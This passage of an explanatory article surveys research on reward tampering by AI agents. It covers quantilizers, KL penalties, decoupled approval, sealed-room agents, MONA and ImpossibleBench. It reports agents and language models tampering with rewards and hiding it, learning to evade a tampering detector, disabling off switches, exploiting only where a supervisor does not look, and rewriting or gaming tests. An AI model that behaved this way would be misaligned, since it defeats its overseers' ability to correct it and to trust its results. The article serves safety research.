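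Doubling the exposure roughly halved the time until exploitation began, as the product εN suggests. By the time it began, the model had already been rewarded between 234 and 804 times for the type of answer it exploited. The formula for the probability of at least one tampering episode therefore shows when learning could start, and a barrier may still be useful for some time after that. But when the researchers blocked the type of answer that a model had exploited first, exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later, because the model switched to another type.

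Difficulty mattered here, as it did in Thaman's benchmark. The model learned to exploit judges only on hard problems. The training method compares the reward for each answer with the average for the same problem, so a worthless answer that earns a reward is further above the average when honest attempts usually fail. An accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones. These results come from one small model trained for 300 steps, and larger models may behave differently.

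Other experiments suggest that a model can fail to discover rare behavior during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a judge known biases, such as a preference for a polite closing tone. In two of its settings, the favored behavior was so uncommon that the model did not learn to exploit the bias in a standard training run. The researchers expect that this would have taken a much longer run, but they did not try one.

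A small change in the agent's earlier training can undo this protection. According to *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement learning. Researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 examples, of which fewer than 200 (1.2%) showed reward hacking. All of them then learned to hack within 100 steps. The reward was no easier to exploit than before, but the models started out more inclined to try.

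### How often models have tampered

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) provides an early count of tampering by a language model. Researchers trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering the user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks looked complete. They then gave the model access to a version of its own code, including its reward function. The model had never trained in this last environment, but it changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the change in 7 of them. A model trained only to be helpful did not tamper in any of 100,000 trials.

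The rate of 45 in 32,768 is about 1 in 730. If ε had that value in a training run, the chance of at least one tampering episode would reach 50% after about 500 episodes. The helpful model's count of zero in 100,000 trials also leaves some risk, because a true rate of 3 in 100,000 would still have a 5% chance of producing that count. At that rate, a further million episodes would almost certainly include some tampering.

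Anthropic warned against applying these results to models in everyday use. The researchers had rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and let it plan in a hidden scratchpad. Training the model not to flatter users greatly reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

Researchers have since seen reward hacking in more realistic conditions. According to Thaman, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that learned to hack rewards in coding environments could go on to deceive and sabotage in some tests. In Thaman's own benchmark, tampering was among the main types of exploit for several models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models that could write to the program that graded their code learned to replace its tests with ones that always passed. The researchers had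 granted this access on purpose, and they note that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than the remedy they studied, which alters the model's internal representations.

The 2024 rate of 0.14% and the 13.9% of runs in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated in Thaman's benchmark do not show a hundredfold rise in tampering, because Thaman counts several other forms of cheating and used different tasks and models. For similar reasons, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling reward hacking rates from different reports, and it does not infer from them that larger models hack more.

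The number of discoveries needed for lasting harm may also be falling. Some recent agents improve themselves by rewriting their harness, the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools and instructions. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later versions of such an agent inherit these changes, so tampering can persist and accumulate. A single change that survives into the next version could therefore cause lasting harm without hundreds of rewarded repetitions.

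### Selecting among possible actions

Some systems generate several candidate actions or answers and choose one by its score. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, draws n candidates from a base policy, such as a language model before further optimization, and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let ε now be the chance that a single candidate tampers.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of choosing a particular candidate y when all rewards differ:

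F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the chance that a random candidate scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. If tampering always scores higher than honest work, the probabilities of all the tampering candidates add up to 1ⁿ − (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is at most nε, because each of the n draws adds at most ε to the risk. If honest work sometimes scores higher, the risk is lower.

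With invented values of ε = 1/10,000 and n = 100, the chance of selecting a candidate that tampers is at most 1%. A barrier that reduces ε a hundredfold lets the designers draw a hundred times as many candidates at the same limit on risk. They may not need that many, because Beirami and colleagues show that the selected answer outscores a fresh draw from the base policy with probability at most n/(n + 1), which is already 99% at n = 100. But this probability doesn't measure how much better the answer is, and the chance of a rare excellent answer may justify drawing more candidates.

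Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a related method called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected reward and then picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy. The derivation of its bound is short:

1. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base policy.
2. The quantilizer gives every other action a probability of zero.
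3. To make the remaining probabilities add up to 1, it multiplies them by 1/q.
4. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, and the chance of tampering is at most ε/q.

For q = 0.01 and ε = 1/10,000, the limit is again 1%. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a formal proof, including the case where an action lies on the boundary of the top fraction. By the same argument, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected harm of its base policy, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

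A full maximizer is different because it always takes the available action with the highest expected return. If any route to tampering has a higher expected return than the task, the maximizer will tamper. Reducing ε, the base policy's chance of tampering, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million doesn't change that. A barrier has to block the route or lower its expected return below the task's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, but a search that favors whatever is special about the rotten one will find it.

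The bounds are only as good as the base policy. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base policy would come from. Human behavior is an obvious candidate, but people also influence their evaluators. If people doing the same job regularly asked leading questions, ε would not be small.

Another difficulty is that the limits add up over repeated choices. If an agent makes 1,000 separate choices, each with a 1% limit, the limits total far more than 100% and together guarantee nothing. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to agents that act over many steps and whose reward signal may be wrong. It leaves open how such an agent could set its own threshold for "good enough".

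Carey tested quantilizers on a hill-climbing car, a hopping robot and a pinball game, each with a reward that differed from the real goal. On all three tasks, an agent that fully optimized the reward scored well on it but badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers did better. But they clearly beat simple imitation of human play only in the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. These tests involved gaming, not tampering, so they suggest only how much usefulness a quantilizer may sacrifice.

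Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is skeptical of limiting optimization because a uniform limit on planning would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. It also notes that such limits assume reward hacking takes more optimization to find than the desired behavior. The free reset action shows how badly this assumption can fail when tampering is easy. Barriers can help make the assumption true by making tampering harder to find without changing the task.

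### When limits on divergence fail

Developers often train language models with a different limit, a penalty for moving away from the base policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the new policy's distribution over answers and Q is the base policy's, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Training then maximizes the average reward minus a multiple of this KL divergence. Because the divergence is an average over answers, it can stay small even if a few answers become vastly more likely. Best-of-n sampling and quantilizers instead limit how much more likely any single answer can become. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for a family of divergences, one of which measures the largest proportional increase in probability. For best-of-n, the bound on that divergence is log n, so no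 answer becomes more than n times as likely.

The difference matters when a rare answer can earn a huge reward. In an invented example, the base policy tampers in one answer in a trillion, and tampering records a reward of a million. A new policy that tampers in one answer in 100,000 raises the average reward by 10. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.00015, although tampering has become ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make tampering at most a hundred times as likely.

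*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but no more utility than the base policy. The paper acknowledges that training may not find these policies, but the penalty does not rule them out.

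A barrier that only makes tampering rarer also adds little to such a penalty, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of how rare tampering is under the base policy. If the barrier reduces the base policy's rate of tampering in the example from one in a trillion to one in 100 trillion, the divergence needed for the same gain in reward rises only from about 0.00015 to 0.0002. The same reduction lowers the quantilizer's bound a hundredfold.

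The penalty works much better when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, relaxing the penalty lets utility grow without limit if it has no upper bound. They examined two open reward models, which are trained to score text as people would, and found that the score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for unusual text with very high scores, they found only modest increases. But errors are probably not independent of utility in practice. In earlier experiments, optimizing for the scores of small reward models eventually made the results worse, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and utility explains this.

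Kwa and colleagues' experiments used models that score text, and the text could not change the recorded score. An agent that can write its own reward may produce much larger errors. They note that a bounded reward prevents the failure they describe, just as a cap on B makes a barrier more effective against an agent that chooses. But a bound can distort the task. In their example of a stock-trading agent, a few very large gains and losses matter a great deal. If the designers clip the agent's reward, the size of a gain or loss beyond the limit no longer affects that reward.

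## How incentive design and isolation rely on each other

Incentive design aims to leave an agent with nothing to gain from tampering, so that it would not tamper even without barriers. Several leading proposals still assume that some part of the system is isolated. Some of these proposals also make a weak barrier more useful by reducing what the agent could gain from getting past it.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

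A standard agent may have an incentive to change its reward function because its later rewards will come from whatever function is in place then. Current-reward-function optimization removes this incentive by having the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function. Everitt and Hutter trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for hypothetical agents that could rewrite any of their own code.

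Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the reward parameters in force at that time. A standard agent planning at time k tries to maximize

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

An agent that uses its current reward function maximizes

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Replacing the function later does not directly raise the second total, because the replacement is never used to compute it. A different Θₖ might give the agent a higher total, but Θₖ was fixed before the agent acted.

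The user may still update the reward function, and the agent will then pursue something else. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, it might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and Hutter call this time-inconsistency and describe two ways to design an agent to deal with it.

In one design, the agent predicts how a change to its reward function would change its behavior, and judges the result by its present function. In the 2021 gridworld, where the function at first wrongly rewards rocks, this agent avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. It doesn't tamper to get an easier reward, but it prevents the user from correcting the function, which is also tampering.

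In the other design, the agent ignores later changes to its function. It chooses each action as if its present function would guide all its future actions, even though it may not. The agent meets the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended, without stepping on the tiles to change them.

This success depends partly on the board's layout. The user stands on the agent's direct route, so an agent with no reason to avoid the user meets them. In the walled gridworld introduced earlier, where both parameters start at +1, the outcome depends on where the user stands.

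| How the agent treats later changes | Is the user on its direct route? | What it delivers | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for them | Yes, but it can go around | Everything | 3 | −1 |
| Ignores them | Yes | Only the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores them | No | Everything | 3 | −1 |

In the last case the agent is gaming a mistaken reward function, not tampering with the correction. It has no reason to avoid the user, but no reason to look for them either. The designers could solve this by placing the user in a doorway the agent must pass through. This restriction on the agent's movements would ensure that the correction takes place, and the incentive design would keep the agent from resisting it.

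The design that plans for changes also has the advantage of protecting the reward function from accidental changes, which an agent that ignores changes has no reason to prevent. Everitt and Hutter therefore think the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let the user change it.

### The three assumptions

Everitt and Hutter state their results in terms of instrumental goals, which are things an agent has reason to bring about because they lead to more reward. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its possible effects. The agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain shows that the goal is possible, but not that the agent has it.

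Their results on current-reward-function optimization use three assumptions, each of which removes some arrows:

- **Private.** The reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
- **Uninformative.** The reward function gives the agent no information about how the world will change.
- **State-based.** Rewards depend on the state of the world, not on what the reward function happens to be at that time.

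Under the private, state-based and uninformative assumptions, the only instrumental goal that an agent planning for later changes can have for its reward function is to preserve it. An agent that ignores later changes has no instrumental goal to influence the function. This second result doesn't need the uninformative assumption, because the agent plans as if it would never see the later functions.

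Each assumption can fail in practice. If other people can inspect the reward function, it can affect the world by being read, so it is not private. The agent may then want to change the function to convince those people that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent that plans for changes may alter the function to see that reaction. A function that gave extra reward when its own parameters had certain values would not be state-based, and the agent would have a direct reason to produce those values.

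The privacy assumption requires a different kind of isolation from the one a wall provides. A wall around the parameter tiles stops the agent from reaching the reward function, whereas privacy requires that the function affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. A reward function can have either kind of isolation without the other. In the original gridworld, it is private but easy to change, and even a well-guarded function is not private if its contents are on public display.

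An invented example shows what a leak can do. The user has corrected the reward function, so diamonds earn +1 and rocks −1, and has left the board. The tiles have no wall around them. A second diamond lies behind a gate that opens only while the rock parameter is +1, so the function is no longer private.

An agent that ignores later changes now has a reason to flip the rock parameter, because under its present reward function delivering two diamonds is worth 2 and delivering one is worth only 1. After the flip, the function also rewards rocks, so the agent delivers both diamonds and both rocks. Its observed reward is 4, but its intended reward is 2 − 2 = 0. Without the gate, it would have left the tile alone and earned an intended reward of 1.

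An agent that plans for changes leaves the tile alone, because it predicts that it would later deliver the rocks, which its present function would score as 2 − 2 = 0. For the other agent, a wall around the tiles would prevent the tampering that its objective no longer discourages, so in this example the barrier is a backup for the incentive design.

A leak removes the guarantee without making tampering certain. If the gate had hidden another rock, the agent would have gained nothing by opening it. Designers who find a leak therefore need to ask what the reward function influences and whether the agent could benefit from that influence. Everitt and Hutter recommend judging each case separately because they expect that the assumptions will not fully hold in many settings.

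Privacy matters beyond this one method, since six of the paper's nine claims assume that the reward function, the user-provided data, or the agent's predictive model of the world is private. Two of the other three are that standard agents may tamper, and the third is that a suitable reward function exists if some policy can reliably do the task.

The private predictive model is part of a remedy for tampering with the reward function's input. Current-reward-function optimization alone would not stop an agent from gluing a picture in front of its camera. The remedy is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations, because an agent that has pasted fake diamonds into its own view can still keep track of where the real ones are. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and nothing outside the agent responds directly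 to those beliefs.

### Decoupled approval

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that each of *REALab*'s movable blocks can pass only a single number. Current-reward-function optimization needs much more information to pass between the agent and whoever provides its feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested a method that needs only one number at a time.

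The agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already takes the future into account, the agent only has to maximize its immediate approval. Ordinary approval training rates the action that the agent takes, so an action that corrupts the rating can make itself look good. Decoupled approval separates the two:

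1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out one of them.
3. The supervisor rates the other.
4. Training makes the rated action more or less likely, depending on the rating.

When ratings are decoupled, the supervisor rates an action drawn independently of the one the agent carries out. Tampering can still corrupt the rating, but the corruption no longer favors the tampering action. In a small example from the paper, the supervisor rates one action at 1 and another at 0, but carrying out the second adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. Under ordinary approval training, the actions appear to earn 1 and 10, so the agent learns to tamper. If the ratings are decoupled and the agent currently chooses each action half the time, the corruption adds 5 on average to both ratings, making them 6 and 5. The agent therefore still learns to prefer the action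 the supervisor prefers.

The general argument uses one property of probabilities. Let k be the action the supervisor rates, δ(k) the true rating, c the corruption, and g(k) the direction of training that makes k more likely. The average change from training is proportional to

E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The last term splits into two averages because the corruption depends on the action the agent carries out, which it drew independently of k. The average of g(k) is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The corruption therefore cancels out on average, however large it is, though it makes training noisier.

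The derivation assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating whichever action the supervisor is rating. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise their own ratings. For example, an assistant might flatter its user in a way that makes the user think better of flattery, and decoupling would not remove its incentive to do so.

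### Results in REALab

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each, then unlocks a door to reach a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed by more than 10 from the feedback supplied. They used both Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly.

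| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average intended return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Secure reward, with tampering detector | 2% | 14.4 |

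The agent with a secure reward received its feedback directly rather than through the blocks, so it had nothing to gain by moving them. It still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, which suggests that the best decoupled agent, which had the same rate, did so largely by accident. The supervisor in this task did not try to recognize or punish tampering.

The tampering detector was a neural network that reduced the agent's reward and ended the episode if it estimated the probability of tampering at above 50%. When the researchers tested it on a standard agent that had not trained with it, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent that trained with the detector learned to evade it, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. The same detector helped the agent with a secure reward, reducing its rate from 6% to 2%. The detector could therefore reduce accidental tampering,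 but it was not reliable against an agent that gained from evading it.

Ordinary approval training also did far better than standard training. Because that agent optimizes only for immediate approval, it has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks. This explains why the advice-trained agent described earlier tampered only when it came close to a block. So if every opportunity to tamper is far from where the task takes the agent, training on immediate approval may be enough without decoupling, although distance does little to stop an agent that plans ahead.

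Barriers may also help when the assumption behind decoupling fails. Uesato and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that a weaker guarantee would still hold if self-aggrandizing actions were unlikely enough at each step. A barrier that made those actions rarer would help meet this condition, even if it could not rule them out.

In Q-learning, a reason to tamper can easily reappear because the agent's policy changes during training. When the policy favors tampering, the agent is likely to draw tampering actions both to carry out and to submit for rating, so high ratings coincide with tampering even though each pair of draws is independent. The method corrects for this by making smaller updates for actions that the agent is more likely to submit for rating. Removing the correction raised tampering in the apple task from 12% to 19%. In the two-action example, the corrected version preferred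 the right action for more than 80% of training in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 15 of 100 for the uncorrected version.

Decoupling also helped in 1,000 randomly generated small problems. Decoupled approval with policy gradients always achieved at least 80% of the return of the agent that supplied its ratings, while ordinary approval did so in only 35% of the problems. Decoupling made no clear difference in a second three-dimensional task, where the supervisor had learned to disapprove of tampering and both kinds of approval kept it to 3% or less.

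In all these experiments, the supervisor was a program that had learned the task with access to the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions accurately without ever seeing their results. Training on the apple task took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate, and the reported results average only two training runs. The experiments show that the method can remove most tampering when the ratings are good, but they don't show how to obtain such ratings.

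### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI), a theoretical agent whose design relies on isolation. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent shows text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

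The design is meant to leave the agent with no use for power outside the room. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over. By then the agent has received all the reward it cares about. This argument depends on both the sealed room and the short horizon. An agent that could act outside the room could influence events that change its reward during the episode, and one with a longer horizon could wait for the operator to carry out its plan after leaving.

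But the agent acts on its beliefs about how the world works, which it has to learn. Two theories might fit all its experience so far. One is that its reward is what the operator enters. The other is that its reward is whatever the computer's memory contains, even if someone changes the memory after the episode. An agent that accepted the second theory could have a reason to influence what the operator does after leaving.

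Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favor theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs to keep track only of the room. They call a theory benign if the rewards it predicts do not depend on outside events that the agent causes in the same episode. The safety theorem says that, as the penalty on memory becomes more severe, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign theories approaches 1. The proof has four steps:

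1. After enough episodes, the theory the agent uses predicts the results of its own behavior almost perfectly.
2. With a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably stop using theories that need more memory than the true one.
3. By assumption, any sufficiently accurate theory that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
4. The theories that the agent continues to use must therefore be benign.

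The proof also assumes that the true theory is among those the agent considers, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. The assumption about memory in the third step is plausible, because modeling the room and the outside world should take more memory than modeling the room alone. Cohen and colleagues found that among programs that performed well on a set of standard tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. This supports the assumption indirectly, but does not show that it holds for theories of the whole world.

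The guarantee applies only in the long run. For the earlier period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They prove that the algorithm would eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. However, it requires far too much computation to run, because it has to consider an enormous number of possible worlds.

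The operator who enters the rewards is inside the room, so the room does not protect the whole reward process. The agent has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. The agent might also threaten the operator. Cohen and colleagues think such threats would be hard to make credible, since the operator could defeat them by doing nothing after leaving. The theorem therefore leaves reward tampering possible, but limits the agent's reasons for it to what the agent can achieve in the room.

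### If the room leaks

Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem for a room with no leaks, but a reader can use their definitions to work out what different leaks would do.

The most damaging leak lets the agent affect the outside world and the results come back in time to change its reward. The true theory of the world is then no longer benign. The third step of the proof fails because it would require the true theory to need more memory than it does. Under such a leak, learning also makes the agent less safe, since an agent that predicts its rewards more accurately is more likely to discover that outside events can raise them.

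If information can leave the room but nothing can return before the episode ends, the agent gains no reward by using the leak. It might cause harm outside by accident, or because the operator asked for something harmful, but it would have no instrumental reason to. A leak that only lets outside events into the room, such as street noise that distracts the operator, also gives the agent no influence outside. But an accurate theory would then have to include some outside events during the episode, so the memory penalty might separate benign theories from others less clearly.

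Even a two-way leak may be useless to the agent if it takes too long to exploit. For example, if an episode has 100 steps and honest work earns a reward of 0.9 per step, honest work earns 90 in total. If exploiting the leak takes T steps that earn nothing, and every later step earns the maximum of 1, the agent earns 100 − T, which is more than 90 only if T is less than 10. In an episode of 10,000 steps, honest work would earn 9,000, and the leak would be worth using whenever T was less than 1,000.

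A barrier that delays the agent by 10 steps is therefore enough in the short episode, but the long one needs a delay of 1,000 steps. This calculation assumes the attempt always succeeds and the agent cannot work while making it. It also depends on the cap on rewards, as did some of the earlier examples of making tampering less worthwhile.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to systems that researchers can train today. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it, including steps that set up an exploit. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the step seems for the future. If an early step looks pointless or suspicious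 to the overseer, a high reward later cannot make up for it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, so it could make its later work easier by writing weak tests. In another, a model could hide information in its text for use in a later step. In the third, a gridworld, the agent could block a camera meant to check its work, an example of tampering with the input to the reward function. Ordinary training led to multi-step reward hacking in these settings, and MONA largely prevented it without the overseer having to detect it.

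MONA does not prevent an exploit that takes only one step, so it offers less protection when the agent chooses among larger actions, such as running a whole program. A barrier can help by making the agent take several steps to reach the reward process. The route remains open, but the agent would have to take early steps that earn no immediate reward and that the overseer has no reason to approve. However, MONA may also keep the agent from learning a good plan that begins with a step whose value the overseer doesn't understand.

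### Which defense comes first

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes capability control, which limits what an AI system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes its goals. He considers capability control a temporary, auxiliary measure at best. Unless people plan to keep a superintelligent system confined forever, they will eventually have to rely on its motives. His categories differ slightly from containment and incentive design, because he counts placing a system in an environment that rewards cooperation as capability control.

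Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *Niceness is the first line of defense*, an article on the website Arbital, that the first defense against a dangerously capable system is that it does not want to harm people or defeat their safety measures. Elsewhere on the site, he argues that designers should never build a system that tries to harm them and then try to stop it. Other defenses remain useful in case the designers have made a mistake, but if the system is searching for a way past those defenses, something has already gone wrong.

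The tampering detector in REALab failed against an agent that gained by evading it, but helped with one that did not. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with training that gives the agent no reason to tamper, so that any tampering the detector misses is not rewarded.

Researchers who work on control protocols give barriers more weight for now because nobody can yet reliably verify what a trained system is trying to do. The REALab researchers knew which agent had a reason to tamper because they had designed its feedback. Developers of a large language model have much less evidence about what it is trying to do. A proof about a training method shows which behavior the method encourages, but the resulting model may behave differently in situations not covered in training. Everitt and Hutter limit their analysis to the objective that designers give the agent, and Uesato and colleagues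 call the analysis of trained models an important open problem.

These positions are compatible if they concern different levels of capability. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are mainly concerned with systems that could defeat almost any barrier, where only good motives would give lasting protection. The argument from verification concerns systems whose motives are uncertain but which existing barriers can still restrain. The positions conflict when a system may already be able to get past its barriers and nobody can verify its motives. Yudkowsky's principle implies that developers should not run such a system, while someone who puts barriers first might run it with more restrictions.

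Designers also need barriers to test whether their incentive design works. The test has to give the agent an opportunity to tamper, because otherwise its good behavior would show only that it couldn't. If the design has failed, the agent will tamper, and a barrier will have to limit the damage. In REALab, the agent could do little damage because it could only move simulated blocks. A test of a more capable agent would need a barrier around the whole experiment, with a way to tamper deliberately left open inside it.

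## What happens when one route to tampering is closed

An agent that has lost one route to tampering may use another instead (substitution). It may also return to the task, stop working, or keep trying the blocked route. In the walled gridworld, an agent that can no longer reach the parameter tiles can avoid the user and still collect 3 per time step. The model in Lyu and colleagues' experiment also substituted, moving to a new type of worthless answer soon after the researchers blocked its first.

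Tampering that remains after designers close a route is not always substitution. As an invented example, suppose an agent tampers in 40 of 100 runs, using route A in 30 and route B in 10, and the designers close route A. If the agent does honest work in the 30 blocked runs, it still tampers in 10, but only through a route it already used. If it now uses route B in 22 runs, it has moved there in 12 of the 30 blocked runs. The substitution rate is

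(use of other routes after − use of other routes before) / use of the closed route before

which here is (22 − 10)/30, or 40%. The barrier is still useful, because total tampering has fallen from 40 runs to 22.

### Agents whose actions are overridden

An agent's response to a block depends partly on how it learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study agents that choose one action but may end up performing another, for instance because a supervisor overrides the choice. They add one function to the standard model of reinforcement learning:

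P(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the agent actually performs action a in state s, given its policy π. The function depends on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

An agent can avoid overrides by moving to states where they are less likely, such as places the supervisor cannot see. It can also adopt a policy that does not trigger them, for example by looking cooperative whenever the supervisor checks. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

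They compare four learning algorithms. The first three estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the value of what follows, but make different assumptions about the agent's next action.

- **Q-learning** assumes that the agent will next perform the action with the highest estimated value.
- **Virtual Sarsa** assumes that the agent will next perform an action drawn from its own policy, with no override.
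- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the action that the agent really performs next, including any override.
- **Evolution strategies** make no such estimates. They compare whole policies by the total reward each one earns.

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa eventually learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode the agent. This requires the agent to perform every action in every state often enough during training.

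Another test of the algorithms used a small environment where the agent chooses to do a task either in a simulation or in reality. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both places. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and the exploit earns 1, while in reality they earn 2 and 3. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would use the exploit there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. In 10% of episodes, the agent goes to the place it did not choose.

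The table shows what each algorithm learned, which was the same in all 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the figures above.

| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
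| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that worked honestly in both places and chose reality would earn 1.8 on average, but none of the algorithms learned to do this. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept running into the block. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody would stop it. Evolution strategies learned to behave well only where the supervisor looked and to use the exploit elsewhere.

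Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms with the lowest reward are arguably the best to use, because their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. The same two algorithms left an off switch alone in one of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, whereas the other two learned to disable it.

Ignoring overrides is a drawback when the agent ought to take them into account. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace many of its own. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink it, and the other two algorithms learned to avoid it.

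The results also depend on whether the learner records the action the agent chose or the one it performed. In these experiments, it recorded the performed action. If it had recorded the chosen action, the override would have looked like an ordinary feature of the environment, and Q-learning could have learned to work around it. Many common barriers work this way. For example, an agent that tries to edit a read-only file chooses the edit and then observes a refusal. Q-learning therefore gives no general protection against substitution. The proofs also cover only agents that store a separate value for each action in each state, which a large language model cannot do.

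### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Researchers can observe how language models respond to a closed route by giving them tasks they cannot complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by changing the tests in two public programming benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. The benchmarks are LiveCodeBench, which contains self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which contains faults to repair in real software projects. In the "conflicting" version, the tests also contradict each other by requiring different results for the same input.

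The researchers told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Because the tests conflicted with the instructions, a model that passed had almost certainly cheated. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and on 76% of the tasks in another version, where the researchers had changed only one expected result.

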